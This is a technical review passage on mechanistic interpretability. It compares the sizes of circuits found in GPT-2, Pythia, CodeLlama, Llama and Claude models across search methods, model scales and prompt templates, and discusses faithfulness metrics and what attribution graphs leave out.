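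Bhaskar and colleagues report the sizes of their GPT-2 circuits as percentages, and multiplying these by the model's total of 32,491 edges gives the edge counts. The faithfulness column mixes several scales. Lower is better for KL divergence, and 0 is a perfect match, while 1 is perfect for the other scores. The completeness score of an attribution graph doesn't measure how well the graph reproduces the output.

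### Heads and MLP blocks

In 2022, Wang and colleagues published what was, to their knowledge, the largest end-to-end attempt yet to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model. Their circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. Three of the classes, the duplicate token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers, are enough for the basic algorithm. Two more provide a second way to detect that "John" has occurred before. Previous token heads record, at the word after the first "John", which word came just before it, and induction heads at the second "John" find that record. The last two classes are the backup name movers and the negative name movers. The negative name movers lower the score of the right name.

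Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit is faithful, complete (it includes everything the model uses for the task) and minimal (it contains nothing unnecessary). The tests supported their explanation but also pointed to gaps in it.

Circuit sizes given in nodes and in edges are not directly comparable. Two heads in different layers can have three edges between them, one for each input of the later head. A circuit of 26 heads could therefore have up to about 900 edges among its heads, not counting edges to and from MLP blocks, so it may not be much smaller than the circuits of about 1,000 edges that automated methods found later.

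Automated searches have since replaced most of the manual work, and newer methods find smaller circuits at the same faithfulness, as Edge Pruning does compared with ACDC. Running the searches on more examples of the indirect-object task doesn't close the gap between methods. When Bhaskar and colleagues raised the number of examples from 200 to 100,000 and kept the size at 3.4% of the edges, the KL divergence of Edge Pruning's circuit fell from 0.25 to 0.20, while that of EAP's circuit rose from 3.47 to 3.78. ACDC improved slightly with 400 examples, but that run took over 11 hours on one GPU, and using 100,000 examples was infeasible.

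EAP does much better on greater-than, another task that researchers have analyzed by hand. The model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17" and should give more probability to the endings 44 to 99 than to 00 to 42. EAP still performed respectably with 0.5% of the edges, or about 160, and did better than ACDC at such small sizes. On two simpler tasks, a single-template version of indirect object identification and a choice between "he" and "she", the results of all three methods were closer together. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that simple tasks suit methods that judge edges one at a time. If so, the 160 edges here and Edge Pruning's 390 for indirect objects differ partly because of the tasks and partly because of how well each method works on them.

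Researchers can check a circuit's size against a known answer only in artificial models. The tool Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so the program determines the correct circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on two such models. One has two layers and computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", and the other has three layers and reverses a list. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly. The test is useful, but it doesn't show that 390 edges is the minimum in GPT-2 small, which learned its weights from text and also uses them for many other tasks.

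Scores for the same task can also measure different behaviour. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of indirect-object prompts right, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it ranked the correct name above the other name 99.3% of the time. The prompts may differ, or the lower figure may require the correct name to rank above every other token in the vocabulary. In the second case, a circuit could reproduce the model's choice between the two names almost perfectly and still leave out the parts that make the model fail on a fifth of the prompts.

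### One circuit for one prompt

Wu and Barez wanted to explain a model's answers to individual questions that don't fit a template, such as why it picks option A in a medical exam question. They call a circuit that explains one such answer a query circuit. Like an attribution graph, a query circuit is specific to one prompt, but its nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks of the original model, so it uses no transcoder and has no reconstruction errors.

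A 1,000-edge circuit that EAP-IG finds in GPT-2 small from a single indirect-object prompt recovers, on average, less than half of the model's performance on that prompt. A circuit of the same size from the whole dataset recovers about 65% of the performance on the dataset. Wu and Barez attribute the poor single-prompt results to noisy gradients, which give some irrelevant edges a high score on any one prompt. Averaging over a dataset reduces the effect of these errors.

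Wu and Barez tested Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model with 386,713 edges, on questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. On the astronomy questions, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the graph, before its circuits did better than randomly chosen edges. This could mean that answering such questions involves a large part of the model.

Wu and Barez show that a better search can find a much smaller circuit for the same model and questions. They had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of each question, used EAP-IG to build a circuit from each of the ten versions, and kept the circuit that was most faithful on the original question. With 5,000 edges, the circuits chosen this way reached an average score of 0.6 on MMLU. Circuits built by running EAP-IG on the original question alone needed 200,000 edges, 40 times as many, to reach the same score.

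The score of 0.6 isn't the usual measure of faithfulness, which becomes erratic on single questions. On one marketing question, the full model gave the correct option 0.04 less probability than the average wrong one. On the corrupted question the difference was −0.16, and in a circuit of 5,000 edges it was +0.10. Because the first two numbers are so close, dividing by the gap between them gives the circuit a faithfulness of 2.15, although it leans towards the right answer and the model leans away from it. Wu and Barez therefore measure how far the circuit's score $m$ is from the full model's score $b$, in either direction, relative to the effect of corrupting the prompt:

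$$1-\min\left(\left|\frac{b-m}{b-b'}\right|,\,1\right)$$

Here $b'$ is the model's score on the corrupted prompt, as before. The marketing circuit's score is further than $b'$ from the model's score on the uncorrupted prompt, so the circuit gets 0.

Since this score can't go below 0, bad circuits average above 0. Randomly chosen edges score 0.1 to 0.2 on the exam questions, and 0.6 should be compared with that. The circuits also include only part of the computation the model uses to answer. The corrupted version of a question keeps the answer options but replaces the question with a bare request for the most likely answer, so edges that process the options the same way with or without the question can drop out. As Wu and Barez intend, the remaining circuit mostly relates the question to the options.

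A more serious worry is that the best of ten circuits might just be lucky, since the procedure selects a circuit by the same score it reports. Two findings are evidence against luck as the main explanation. First, taking the best of ten random circuits doesn't help until they have more than 50,000 edges. Second, for one indirect-object prompt, Wu and Barez compared six circuits from different versions of the prompt with the circuit for the whole task, each with 500 edges. All seven shared 66 edges, which would practically never happen if the searches chose edges at random. Still, 66 is only 13% of each circuit, so most of the edges in any one of them depend on the prompt's wording.

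Wu and Barez also tested whether more faithful circuits are more useful. They took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small favours a gender stereotype, used a sparse autoencoder to find gender-related features at the nodes of each circuit, and set those features to zero. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits when they used the most faithful of the ten circuits for each prompt, and by 0.23 when they used the least faithful. The most faithful circuits also gave a larger reduction per feature removed, so the difference was not only due to their containing more gender features.

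### Features and neurons

In 2024, Marks and colleagues published a method that can run without supervision and used it to find thousands of circuits for behaviours that a program had picked out.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI write that this approach can explain a model's behaviour only with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. They don't specify the task or the level of faithfulness. Arora and colleagues found much smaller feature circuits, with a few hundred nodes, on a grammar benchmark that Marks and colleagues had used. The two results differ less than they seem to, because 1,000 nodes form up to 499,500 pairs, so a circuit of around that size has hundreds of thousands of edges unless the researcher also prunes the edges. Arora and colleagues also count error terms as nodes. One such node can stand for everything that the autoencoder failed to capture at one place,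 which helps a small circuit appear faithful.

Attribution graphs, built from transcoder features, followed in March 2025. Their size before pruning depends on how many features are active per token. In the largest transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained, the average was 88 for their 18-layer model and 235 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. At 235 per token, a ten-token prompt has 2,350 active features, which form up to 2.8 million pairs. These averages are partly a choice, since Ameisen and colleagues set the training penalty to get values in the low hundreds.

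Arora and colleagues question whether learned features are needed to get small circuits. Their main test is subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". Harder versions put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of prompts to rank the neurons and 40 held-out pairs to test the circuit. They kept the top neurons and replaced every other neuron's activity with its average.

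Two changes made neurons competitive with features. The first was to measure neurons at a different point in the MLP block. An MLP block computes a long vector of neuron activations by applying a nonlinear function to each entry separately, then multiplies that vector by a matrix to get the block's output. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the output as the "neurons". Arora and colleagues used the activations before the matrix, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They think this is because applying the nonlinear function to each activation separately makes the model more likely to learn a distinct role for each one. The function is not applied to the entries of the output, which are weighted sums of all the block's neurons.

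The second change is RelP, a better way to rank the neurons. Like EAP, it multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two prompts by a gradient, but it takes the gradient from a copy of the model whose nonlinear steps have been made linear around the current input. This requires one backward run, while the integrated gradients that Arora and colleagues used as the alternative require ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to perfect faithfulness. Replacing those neurons with their averages while leaving the rest intact almost eliminated the preference for the right verb. The final tests all used the original model, so flaws in the linear copy can lead to a poor choice of neurons but can't inflate the scores.

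The model has more than 450,000 neurons at each token position, so 200 is a tiny number. But attention heads aren't nodes in this circuit and continue to work in full. The test also keeps all the connections among the 200 neurons. When Arora and colleagues pruned edges, starting from the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. They describe this as 10% of the candidates, but it is 20% of the 500,000 they give as the maximum, so the edge count may be off by a factor of two. Either way, it is far more than the 19,900 pairs that 200 neurons can form. By the stricter test of edges, the circuit for a simple point of grammar is a hundred times larger than CodeLlama-13B's circuit for Boolean expressions, which is measured in heads and MLP blocks.

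Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features beat neurons on every measure, which seems to conflict with the neuron result. But they chose neurons by how active they were and set all those below a threshold to zero, and a neuron's activity doesn't reliably indicate how much it affects a particular answer. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues never tried keeping the tracing method and replacing features with neurons. Even so, grammar tests can't show whether neurons do as well as features on questions that depend on narrow concepts.

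Arora and colleagues studied a question from earlier work on attribution graphs: what is the capital of the state containing Dallas? After excluding 12 neurons by hand, they kept the 257 others that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the top five answers. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that the earlier work had found with transcoder features in a different model. Changing a group's activity altered the answer as expected for five of the six groups. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" neurons led the model to name the capital of another state. These experiments support the role of the 23 neurons but don't show what the other 234 contribute.

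### What the counts leave out

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't explain those patterns. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after another "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally" because an induction head attends to the word that followed the first "Aunt". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the head attended to that word.

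Omissions from a graph matter more for a multiple-choice question, because readers can't simply guess the missing mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865. In the graph, the model answers "B" because of a feature that is active on tokens after "(B)". The graph doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Further experiments, which the graph hadn't suggested, found three features that seem to mark correct answers and do affect the choice. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs essentially useless. In such cases, a small graph doesn't mean that the computation is simple, because the graph leaves out the difficult part.

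Circuits of heads and MLP blocks don't have this particular gap when each head has separate query and key inputs, because edges into those inputs show which components shaped the attention pattern. Adding the same information to a graph of features is expensive. A head decides how much position $q$ attends to position $k$ by computing $x_q^\top W x_k$, where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the vectors at the two positions and $W$ combines the head's query and key weights. If each vector is a sum of features, with activations $a_i$ and directions $d_i$ at $q$ and $a_j$ and $d_j$ at $k$, then

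$$x_q^\top W x_k=\sum_i\sum_j a_i a_j\,d_i^\top W d_j$$

Each term in an attention score corresponds to a pair of features, one at each position. With 100 active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 terms. In a ten-token prompt, each token can attend to itself and all earlier tokens, so each head has 55 scores and 550,000 terms. Pruning can remove most of these terms, but they add to the existing edges, and their number grows with the square of the number of active features.

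Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs in this way later in 2025. Gao and colleagues write that Kamath's team made progress on explaining attention patterns but usually didn't get simple circuits, because the relevant interactions were spread over many heads. Ameisen and colleagues had expected this problem. If several heads perform a function together, a graph for any one of them can be misleading, and a graph for all of them multiplies the number of terms again.

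Error nodes are a different kind of omission. They appear in the graph and in its node count, but nobody can interpret them, and a single one can stand for a complicated computation. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%. On unusual text, most of the nodes can be error nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, it refused, but they could not trace what had set off the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

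Cross-layer transcoders can also hide steps by merging them. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", a graph made with ordinary transcoders contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph replaces them with features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, and little is lost if the seven features only repeat one another. But in the ordinary graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph has the wrong structure.

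Attribution graphs contain only active features, but a feature can also matter because something has switched it off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. The model can say which sport Michael Jordan plays partly because these "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph omits them. Researchers can add inactive features by hand if they already suspect which ones matter. Adding all of them isn't feasible, because a transcoder for Haiku has up to 30 million features and only a few hundred are active on any token.

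Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features that were active in at least one of the two. This method requires a researcher to think of the right contrast. They also suggest searching for inactive features that would become active if a single other feature were removed. Researchers would not have to think of a contrast, but the search would add nodes to graphs that are already hard to read.

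## How circuit size changes with model size

The circuits compared so far differ in task, method and granularity as well as model, so they can't show how a circuit changes as models grow. Studying that requires applying one search method to a family of models that differ in little except size. Most of the evidence comes from the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text at sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

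Circuit size can mean the number of nodes, the number of edges or the share of the model's edges, and a circuit can grow by one measure while shrinking by another. For example, if a model's number of heads doubles, its whole graph has about four times as many edges. If the circuit's nodes and edges also double, its share of the model's edges falls by about half.

### More nodes, similar algorithm

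Tigges and colleagues published the first systematic study of how circuit size changes with model size in 2024. They searched for circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at 154 checkpoints in each model's training. The four tasks were indirect object identification, greater-than, subject–verb agreement, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. For each model and task, they averaged the number of nodes a circuit needed to keep 80% of the model's performance, and correlated these averages with model size. The correlation was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for indirect objects and for agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns.

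Each correlation rests on at most six models, because Pythia has only six sizes in this range. Averaging over checkpoints makes each model's figure steadier but doesn't add models. With six points and no real relationship, a correlation of 0.72 or stronger, in either direction, would occur by chance about 11% of the time, and one of 0.6 or stronger about 21% of the time. Only the greater-than correlation is unlikely to arise by chance (about 1.5%). All four correlations are positive, which adds some support for a real relationship, but they aren't independent because they come from the same models.

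The smallest model, Pythia-70m, is also a doubtful data point because it never learns to identify indirect objects. Tigges and colleagues leave it out when they study how the models do the task, but it has the smallest circuit in their plot of node counts for that task. The size of that circuit means little, because the circuit keeps 80% of almost no performance. The search may also have favoured small circuits in small models, because its initial range ended at 5% of the edges, which is fewer than 200 edges in Pythia-70m and tens of thousands in Pythia-2.8b.

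Larger Pythia models also have more nodes to choose from. Pythia-70m has 48 heads and 6 MLP blocks, while Pythia-2.8b has 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks. Across the six models, the total number of these components correlates with the number of parameters at 0.90. If a search returned a random tenth of every model's components, the size of its circuits would therefore correlate with parameter count as strongly as in the strongest of the four correlations. Larger models' circuits probably have more nodes, but we can't tell from this whether those models do anything more complicated.

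Larger models seem to identify indirect objects in much the same way as smaller ones. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models with at least 160 million parameters use the same three steps as GPT-2 small, with largely the same kinds of heads. One difference is that copy suppression heads help in Pythia because they lower the score of the wrong name, while in GPT-2 small they lower the score of the right one.

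The researchers measured how much of each step these heads account for by ablating them and dividing the effect by the effect of ablating every head that could have influenced the step. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer. Unlike other models, though, Pythia-160m has no duplicate token heads in its circuit.

Circuit size can also change during training, while the number of parameters stays fixed. In Pythia-160m, one head began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which raises the score of the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, lost that role late in training, and another head took it over. The algorithm for identifying indirect objects stayed stable through such changes. The number of nodes was steady in some cases and fluctuated considerably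 in others, and Tigges and colleagues found no clear pattern by model or task. A difference of a few nodes between two models may therefore be due only to when training ended.

### More edges, but a smaller share

The best evidence on edges comes from Bayat Makou and colleagues, who ran ACDC on five Pythia models. The task was to copy a token that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. They report the average fraction of each model's edges that are in the circuit. Multiplying that fraction by the model's total number of edges gives the circuit's size. The last column shows how many edges EAP-IG needed to recover about half of the full model's accuracy.

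| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Edges in the model | Edge fraction (ACDC) | Circuit edges (ACDC) | Circuit edges (EAP-IG, half of accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 6 × 8 | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 | 600 |
| Pythia-160m | 12 × 12 | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 2,800 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 | 10,600 |
| Pythia-1b | 16 × 8 | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 | 2,700 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 | 11,300 |

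The circuit that ACDC finds contains 30.9% of the edges in the smallest model and 2.8% of those in the largest, but the largest model's circuit has more than five times as many edges. Neither the fraction nor the number of edges changes steadily with model size. Pythia-1b has more than twice as many parameters as Pythia-410m, but its circuit has only about a quarter as many edges.

The figures look much more regular when ordered by the models' number of heads and MLP blocks. Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b each have 7.6 times as many of these components as Pythia-70m, and their circuits have 8.7 and 5.5 times as many edges, respectively. In all five models, ACDC's circuit has between 5 and 10 times as many edges as the model has heads and MLP blocks in total.

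The total number of edges in the model rises much faster, by a factor of 61, which accounts for most of the fall in edge fraction. If a circuit had grown exactly in proportion to the number of components, its share of the edges would have fallen from 30.9% in Pythia-70m to 3.8% in the two models with the largest graphs. ACDC kept 4.4% and 2.8% of the edges in those two models.

### Same graph, more parameters

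Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b have identical graphs, but the larger model has more than three times as many parameters, mainly because its vectors are twice as long. Comparing the two separates the effect of model size from the effect of graph size.

ACDC kept about a third fewer edges in the larger model, but the higher threshold used there could account for the whole difference.

The EAP-IG results allow a fairer comparison because the circuits had to meet a minimum level of performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried ten circuit sizes per model, set as multiples of the size of ACDC's circuit, and looked for the smallest that recovered at least half of the full model's accuracy. In Pythia-410m, that circuit had about 10,600 edges, 3 times as many as ACDC's, and got 58% of the answers right. In Pythia-1.4b, it had about 11,300 edges, 5 times as many as ACDC's, and got 60% right. The true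 minimum for either model could be well below these figures because they tested so few sizes, but there is no sign that tripling the parameters made much difference to circuit size.

Pythia-160m and Pythia-1b allow a rougher comparison. Their graphs are similar in size, although Pythia-1b has about six times as many parameters. EAP-IG needed about 2,800 edges in Pythia-160m, with an accuracy of 49%, and about 2,700 in Pythia-1b, with an accuracy of 58%. On this task, the number of edges in a circuit seems to depend much more on the number of heads and layers than on the number of parameters.

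Circuits with similar edge counts can still differ in complexity. When a model's vectors get longer and the number of heads stays the same, each head gets wider. Heads in Pythia-1.4b are twice as wide as those in Pythia-410m, and heads in Pythia-1b are four times as wide as those in Pythia-160m. A wider head can move more information between positions, but it still counts as one node, and each of its connections still counts as one edge.

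### Circuits in much larger models

CodeLlama-13B has about nine times as many parameters as Pythia-1.4b. Bhaskar and colleagues used Edge Pruning to find circuits in CodeLlama-13B for Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". The expressions have three to six literals, with brackets nested up to three deep. They found one circuit for prompts that contain an instruction and another for prompts that contain three solved examples. Each circuit leaves out more than 99.96% of the model's edges.

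| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

Each circuit's accuracy is within three percentage points of the full model's on the kind of prompt used to find it. This overstates how closely they match, because a circuit and the model can answer different prompts correctly. The circuits give the same answer as the full model on 90% and 91% of these prompts. With two possible answers, choosing at random would match the model about half the time.

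The same method found a circuit of about 390 edges for indirect objects in GPT-2 small. CodeLlama's graph has 119 times as many edges as GPT-2 small's, but its circuits have only three to four times as many as that circuit. They are also smaller than ACDC's circuit for copying in Pythia-410m, although Bhaskar and colleagues count each head's query, key and value inputs separately, which tends to raise the number of edges. These comparisons involve different tasks and levels of faithfulness, and the Pythia comparison also involves different search methods. Still, they show that a model with 1,600 heads doesn't need tens of thousands of edges for every task. Bhaskar and colleagues examined only a small region of the CodeLlama circuit by hand and describe a full interpretation as challenging.

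*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a still larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. It examined how the model picks the letter of the correct option in a multiple-choice question once it has identified the correct answer text. Activation patching and related methods still worked at that scale, and the researchers used them to find a small set of heads and MLP blocks that act on the output.

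Some of these heads attend to the letter of the correct option. On ordinary questions, Lieberum and colleagues could compress the heads' queries, keys and values into far fewer dimensions without losing performance. The compressed queries and keys seemed to represent an option's place in the list, such as "third item", but this explained only part of what the heads did when the options had random labels. The set of nodes is small partly because it covers only the last stage of answering and leaves out how Chinchilla works out which answer is right, so the number of nodes doesn't measure the size of a whole circuit.

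*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports that circuit size increases steadily in models up to 70 billion parameters, but its figures deserve little weight. Uddin and colleagues looked for circuits of transcoder features for addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Their circuits grow from 49 nodes and 341 edges in GPT-2 small to 347 nodes and 8,923 edges in Llama-70B, while the circuit's accuracy as a share of the full model's falls from 0.97 to 0.82. They call a circuit sufficient only if this share is above 0.9, and none of their modular-arithmetic circuits reaches that level in models of 2.8 billion parameters or more. Keeping this share the same across models would presumably require even larger circuits in the big models.

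The circuits also leave out attention. The dictionaries of features are about ten times larger for Llama-70B than for GPT-2 small, so the larger model again has more available nodes. Other details raise doubts about the experiments. Uddin and colleagues list an exhaustive search of GPT-2 small that finished in four hours, but trying every subset of even 100 nodes would mean testing more than $10^{30}$ circuits. They also report that ACDC ran out of memory on Pythia-1.4b, but Bayat Makou and colleagues ran it successfully on that model.

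### Why larger models have larger circuits

Tigges and colleagues attribute the growth in node counts to more heads doing the same job, not necessarily to more specialized heads. Suppose a step has to raise the right name's lead by 3 logits. One head could supply all 3, or six heads could supply 0.5 each. In the second case, a circuit that must keep 80% of the effect needs five heads instead of one. The circuit then has more nodes, but someone who understands one of the heads may already understand the rest.

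Redundancy could also take the form of backup routes, where either of two routes is enough for the behaviour. ACDC would keep only one, so backup routes should make its circuits vary from run to run without making them larger. Bayat Makou and colleagues did find more variation in larger models. They ran ACDC three times on the same kind of tokens, with fresh prompts each time, and 68–73% of the edges in Pythia-70m's circuits appeared in all three runs, compared with 21–27% for Pythia-1.4b. Circuits from one run still performed about equally well on prompts from another.

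A ranking method such as EAP-IG should respond differently to backup routes, because it tends to give two equivalent routes similar scores and so to keep both or neither. If larger models have more backup routes, the ratio of edges EAP-IG needs to edges ACDC needs should grow with model size. This fits the results, since EAP-IG needed 1.5 times as many edges in Pythia-70m, 2 to 3 times as many in the next three models, and 5 times as many in Pythia-1.4b. But EAP-IG's gradient estimates may also be less accurate in some of the larger models, which would have a similar effect.

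Larger models could also use separate heads for steps that a single head performs in a small model. There is little evidence of this for indirect objects, where the same three steps account for much of the effect at every scale. The duplicate token heads that are missing from Pythia-160m could be a minor example. However, the tests that Tigges and colleagues used can only detect roles that researchers have already described. A head with an unfamiliar role would count as unclassified, and at some steps such heads could account for nearly half of the effect.

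The simplest explanation is that larger models usually have more heads and layers to count. It fits the Pythia results well, since circuit size follows the size of the graph even where the number of parameters doesn't. It also explains why some studies can't help settle the question. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, but it defined each prompt's circuit as the highest-scoring nodes, up to a fixed percentage of the model's total. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks and Qwen3 4B has 1,188, so a circuit made of the top 10% has 23 nodes in Gemma and 119 in Qwen, whatever the task.

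Their results do suggest one way extra layers could enlarge a circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of the nodes but up to 41% of a circuit, and many of the same blocks appear in circuits for unrelated tasks. For circuits found with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. If circuits generally include most of the MLP blocks, a deeper model will have a larger circuit for almost any task because it has more MLP blocks.

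These causes are hard to separate with so few models. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that across the five models they studied, the shape of the graph, the amount of redundancy and the accuracy on the task all change with the number of parameters. Shared roles and a larger number of heads may also be compatible explanations, because a model needs many heads to spread a job over them.

### Tasks that small models can already do

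Nearly all the Pythia evidence comes from tasks on which larger models have little or no advantage. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could do, and every model except the weakest tended to reach about the same performance by the end of training. On the copying task, all models with at least 160 million parameters were right at least 92.9% of the time. The extra nodes and edges in larger models therefore bring little or no improvement on these tasks, which is another reason to suspect redundancy or a larger supply of heads.

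Tigges and colleagues consider it very possible that complex tasks would show different trends, because they allow a greater variety of algorithms. A model that can only just do a task may use a roundabout method, while a larger model may have learned one with fewer steps. Or the larger model may succeed by carrying out a longer chain of steps, in which case its circuit would be larger because there are more steps to understand.

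The results from larger models don't settle this. In Wu and Barez's work on single prompts, circuits of 5,000 edges scored 0.6 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.4 in Llama-3-8B. The larger model may have needed more edges, but this is weak evidence because it comes from one search method at one circuit size. The Boolean circuits in CodeLlama have no counterpart in a smaller model of the same family. A better test would use a task that gets harder in measurable steps, such as Boolean expressions with more deeply nested brackets, and a family of models that can all solve at least the easier versions. Researchers could then hold faithfulness fixed and see whether circuits grow with model size, with task difficulty, or only when both increase.

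## What happens to a circuit when the task is broadened

Most of the task circuits described so far come from prompts that fit a few templates. For the indirect-object task, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) fills sentence templates with names, places and objects from lists. Half the prompts introduce the recipient first, and the other half introduce the giver first, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". A person would count many other sentences as the same task, including sentences with three people, passive sentences and sentences in French. The size of a circuit for this broader task depends on whether the model handles the new sentences in the same way and on how researchers combine results from different prompts.

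The algorithm that researchers have attributed to a circuit can stop applying after even a small change to the prompt. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), one variant of the running example adds the sentence "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. Both names now occur twice, so an algorithm that finds the repeated name and suppresses it has no basis for choosing between them. With a further sentence about Mary, the same algorithm should output "John". A circuit found on the original template might still work on such prompts, but the usual explanation of it wouldn't cover them.

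### Union, intersection and average

Suppose a search finds one circuit for each of two templates. The union contains every edge in at least one circuit, and the intersection contains only the edges in both. If each circuit has 200 edges and they share 10, the union has 200 + 200 − 10 = 390 edges and the intersection has 10. A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the size of the intersection divided by that of the union, which here is 10/390, or 2.6%. Two random sets of 200 edges from GPT-2 small's graph would share about one edge, so even this small overlap is more than chance would produce.

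The gap between the union and the intersection of the circuits widens as researchers add templates, because each new circuit can add edges to the union and remove edges from the intersection, but not the reverse. If 20 circuits of 200 edges each share the same 10 edges and have no other overlap, the union has 3,810 edges and the intersection has 10. A middle option is to keep the edges that appear in at least a chosen share of the circuits, such as half.

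Researchers using EAP-IG usually average each edge's score over all prompts and keep the edges with the largest absolute averages. They choose how many edges to keep, so the circuit's size doesn't show how varied the prompts were. Suppose two templates each have a circuit of 200 edges, 10 of them shared, and an edge scores 1 on a template whose circuit contains it and 0 otherwise. The 10 shared edges average 1 and the other 380 average 0.5, so a combined circuit of 200 edges can include the shared edges and only half of the others. If the scores on one template are twice as large, all 190 of the remaining edges come from that template. An edge that scores +1 on one template and −1 on the other averages 0 and is left out, although it matters for both.

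### Different sentences, different circuits

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts drawn from several templates. All the circuits had the same size, chosen so that the average faithfulness error was below 0.2. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. Circuits also varied with the template on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

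Some variation between circuits comes from the search method, and Wu and colleagues tried to reduce it. EAP-IG multiplies the whole change in an activation by an average gradient, but the activation may change a lot on one part of the path from the corrupted input to the clean one and stand still on another. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change that occurs at that step. For an activation $a$, a score $M$ and $K$ steps, the result is

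$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\Big|_{k}\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^{k}\big)$$

If an activation moves from 0 to 1 only in the last of five steps, the gradient might be 2 at the first four points and 0 at the fifth. EAP-IG then gives a score of 1.6, even though the gradient is zero when the activation changes, while CEAP gives 0. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on fresh samples from the same template, CEAP's circuits generally overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did. Random variation should also affect circuits within a group, so it can't explain why the two groups barely overlap.

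Wu and colleagues argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in endless ways. In one case, they patched a circuit found on one prompt to make the model favour plural verbs on another, but the model favoured singular verbs. This shows that steering a model through a task circuit can fail on unfamiliar wording. However, the templates in their GPT-2 experiment fell into only two groups, so the number of circuits needn't grow with the number of templates. Training sparser models doesn't clearly solve the problem. Different templates still used different circuits in weight-sparse models, and although the overlap between templates rose with sparsity, so did the overlap between unrelated tasks.

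In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) also found families of prompts within the indirect-object task, and they examined how the model processes each family differently. To find out why an attention head attends to a particular token, their method, ACC++, splits the head's attention score into contributions from earlier components, each along a single direction that the head can read. It then removes the largest contributions until the head no longer attends to that token. The removed contributions, which they call signals, become the edges of the circuit. A circuit for one indirect-object prompt has about 150 edges in GPT-2 small.

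Circuits were traced for prompts in both name orders and with 15 different wordings. GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clusters, one for each name order, and the wording made no clear difference. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller clusters that corresponded to the wording. The natural way to divide a task therefore depends on the model, and researchers can't determine it from the prompts.

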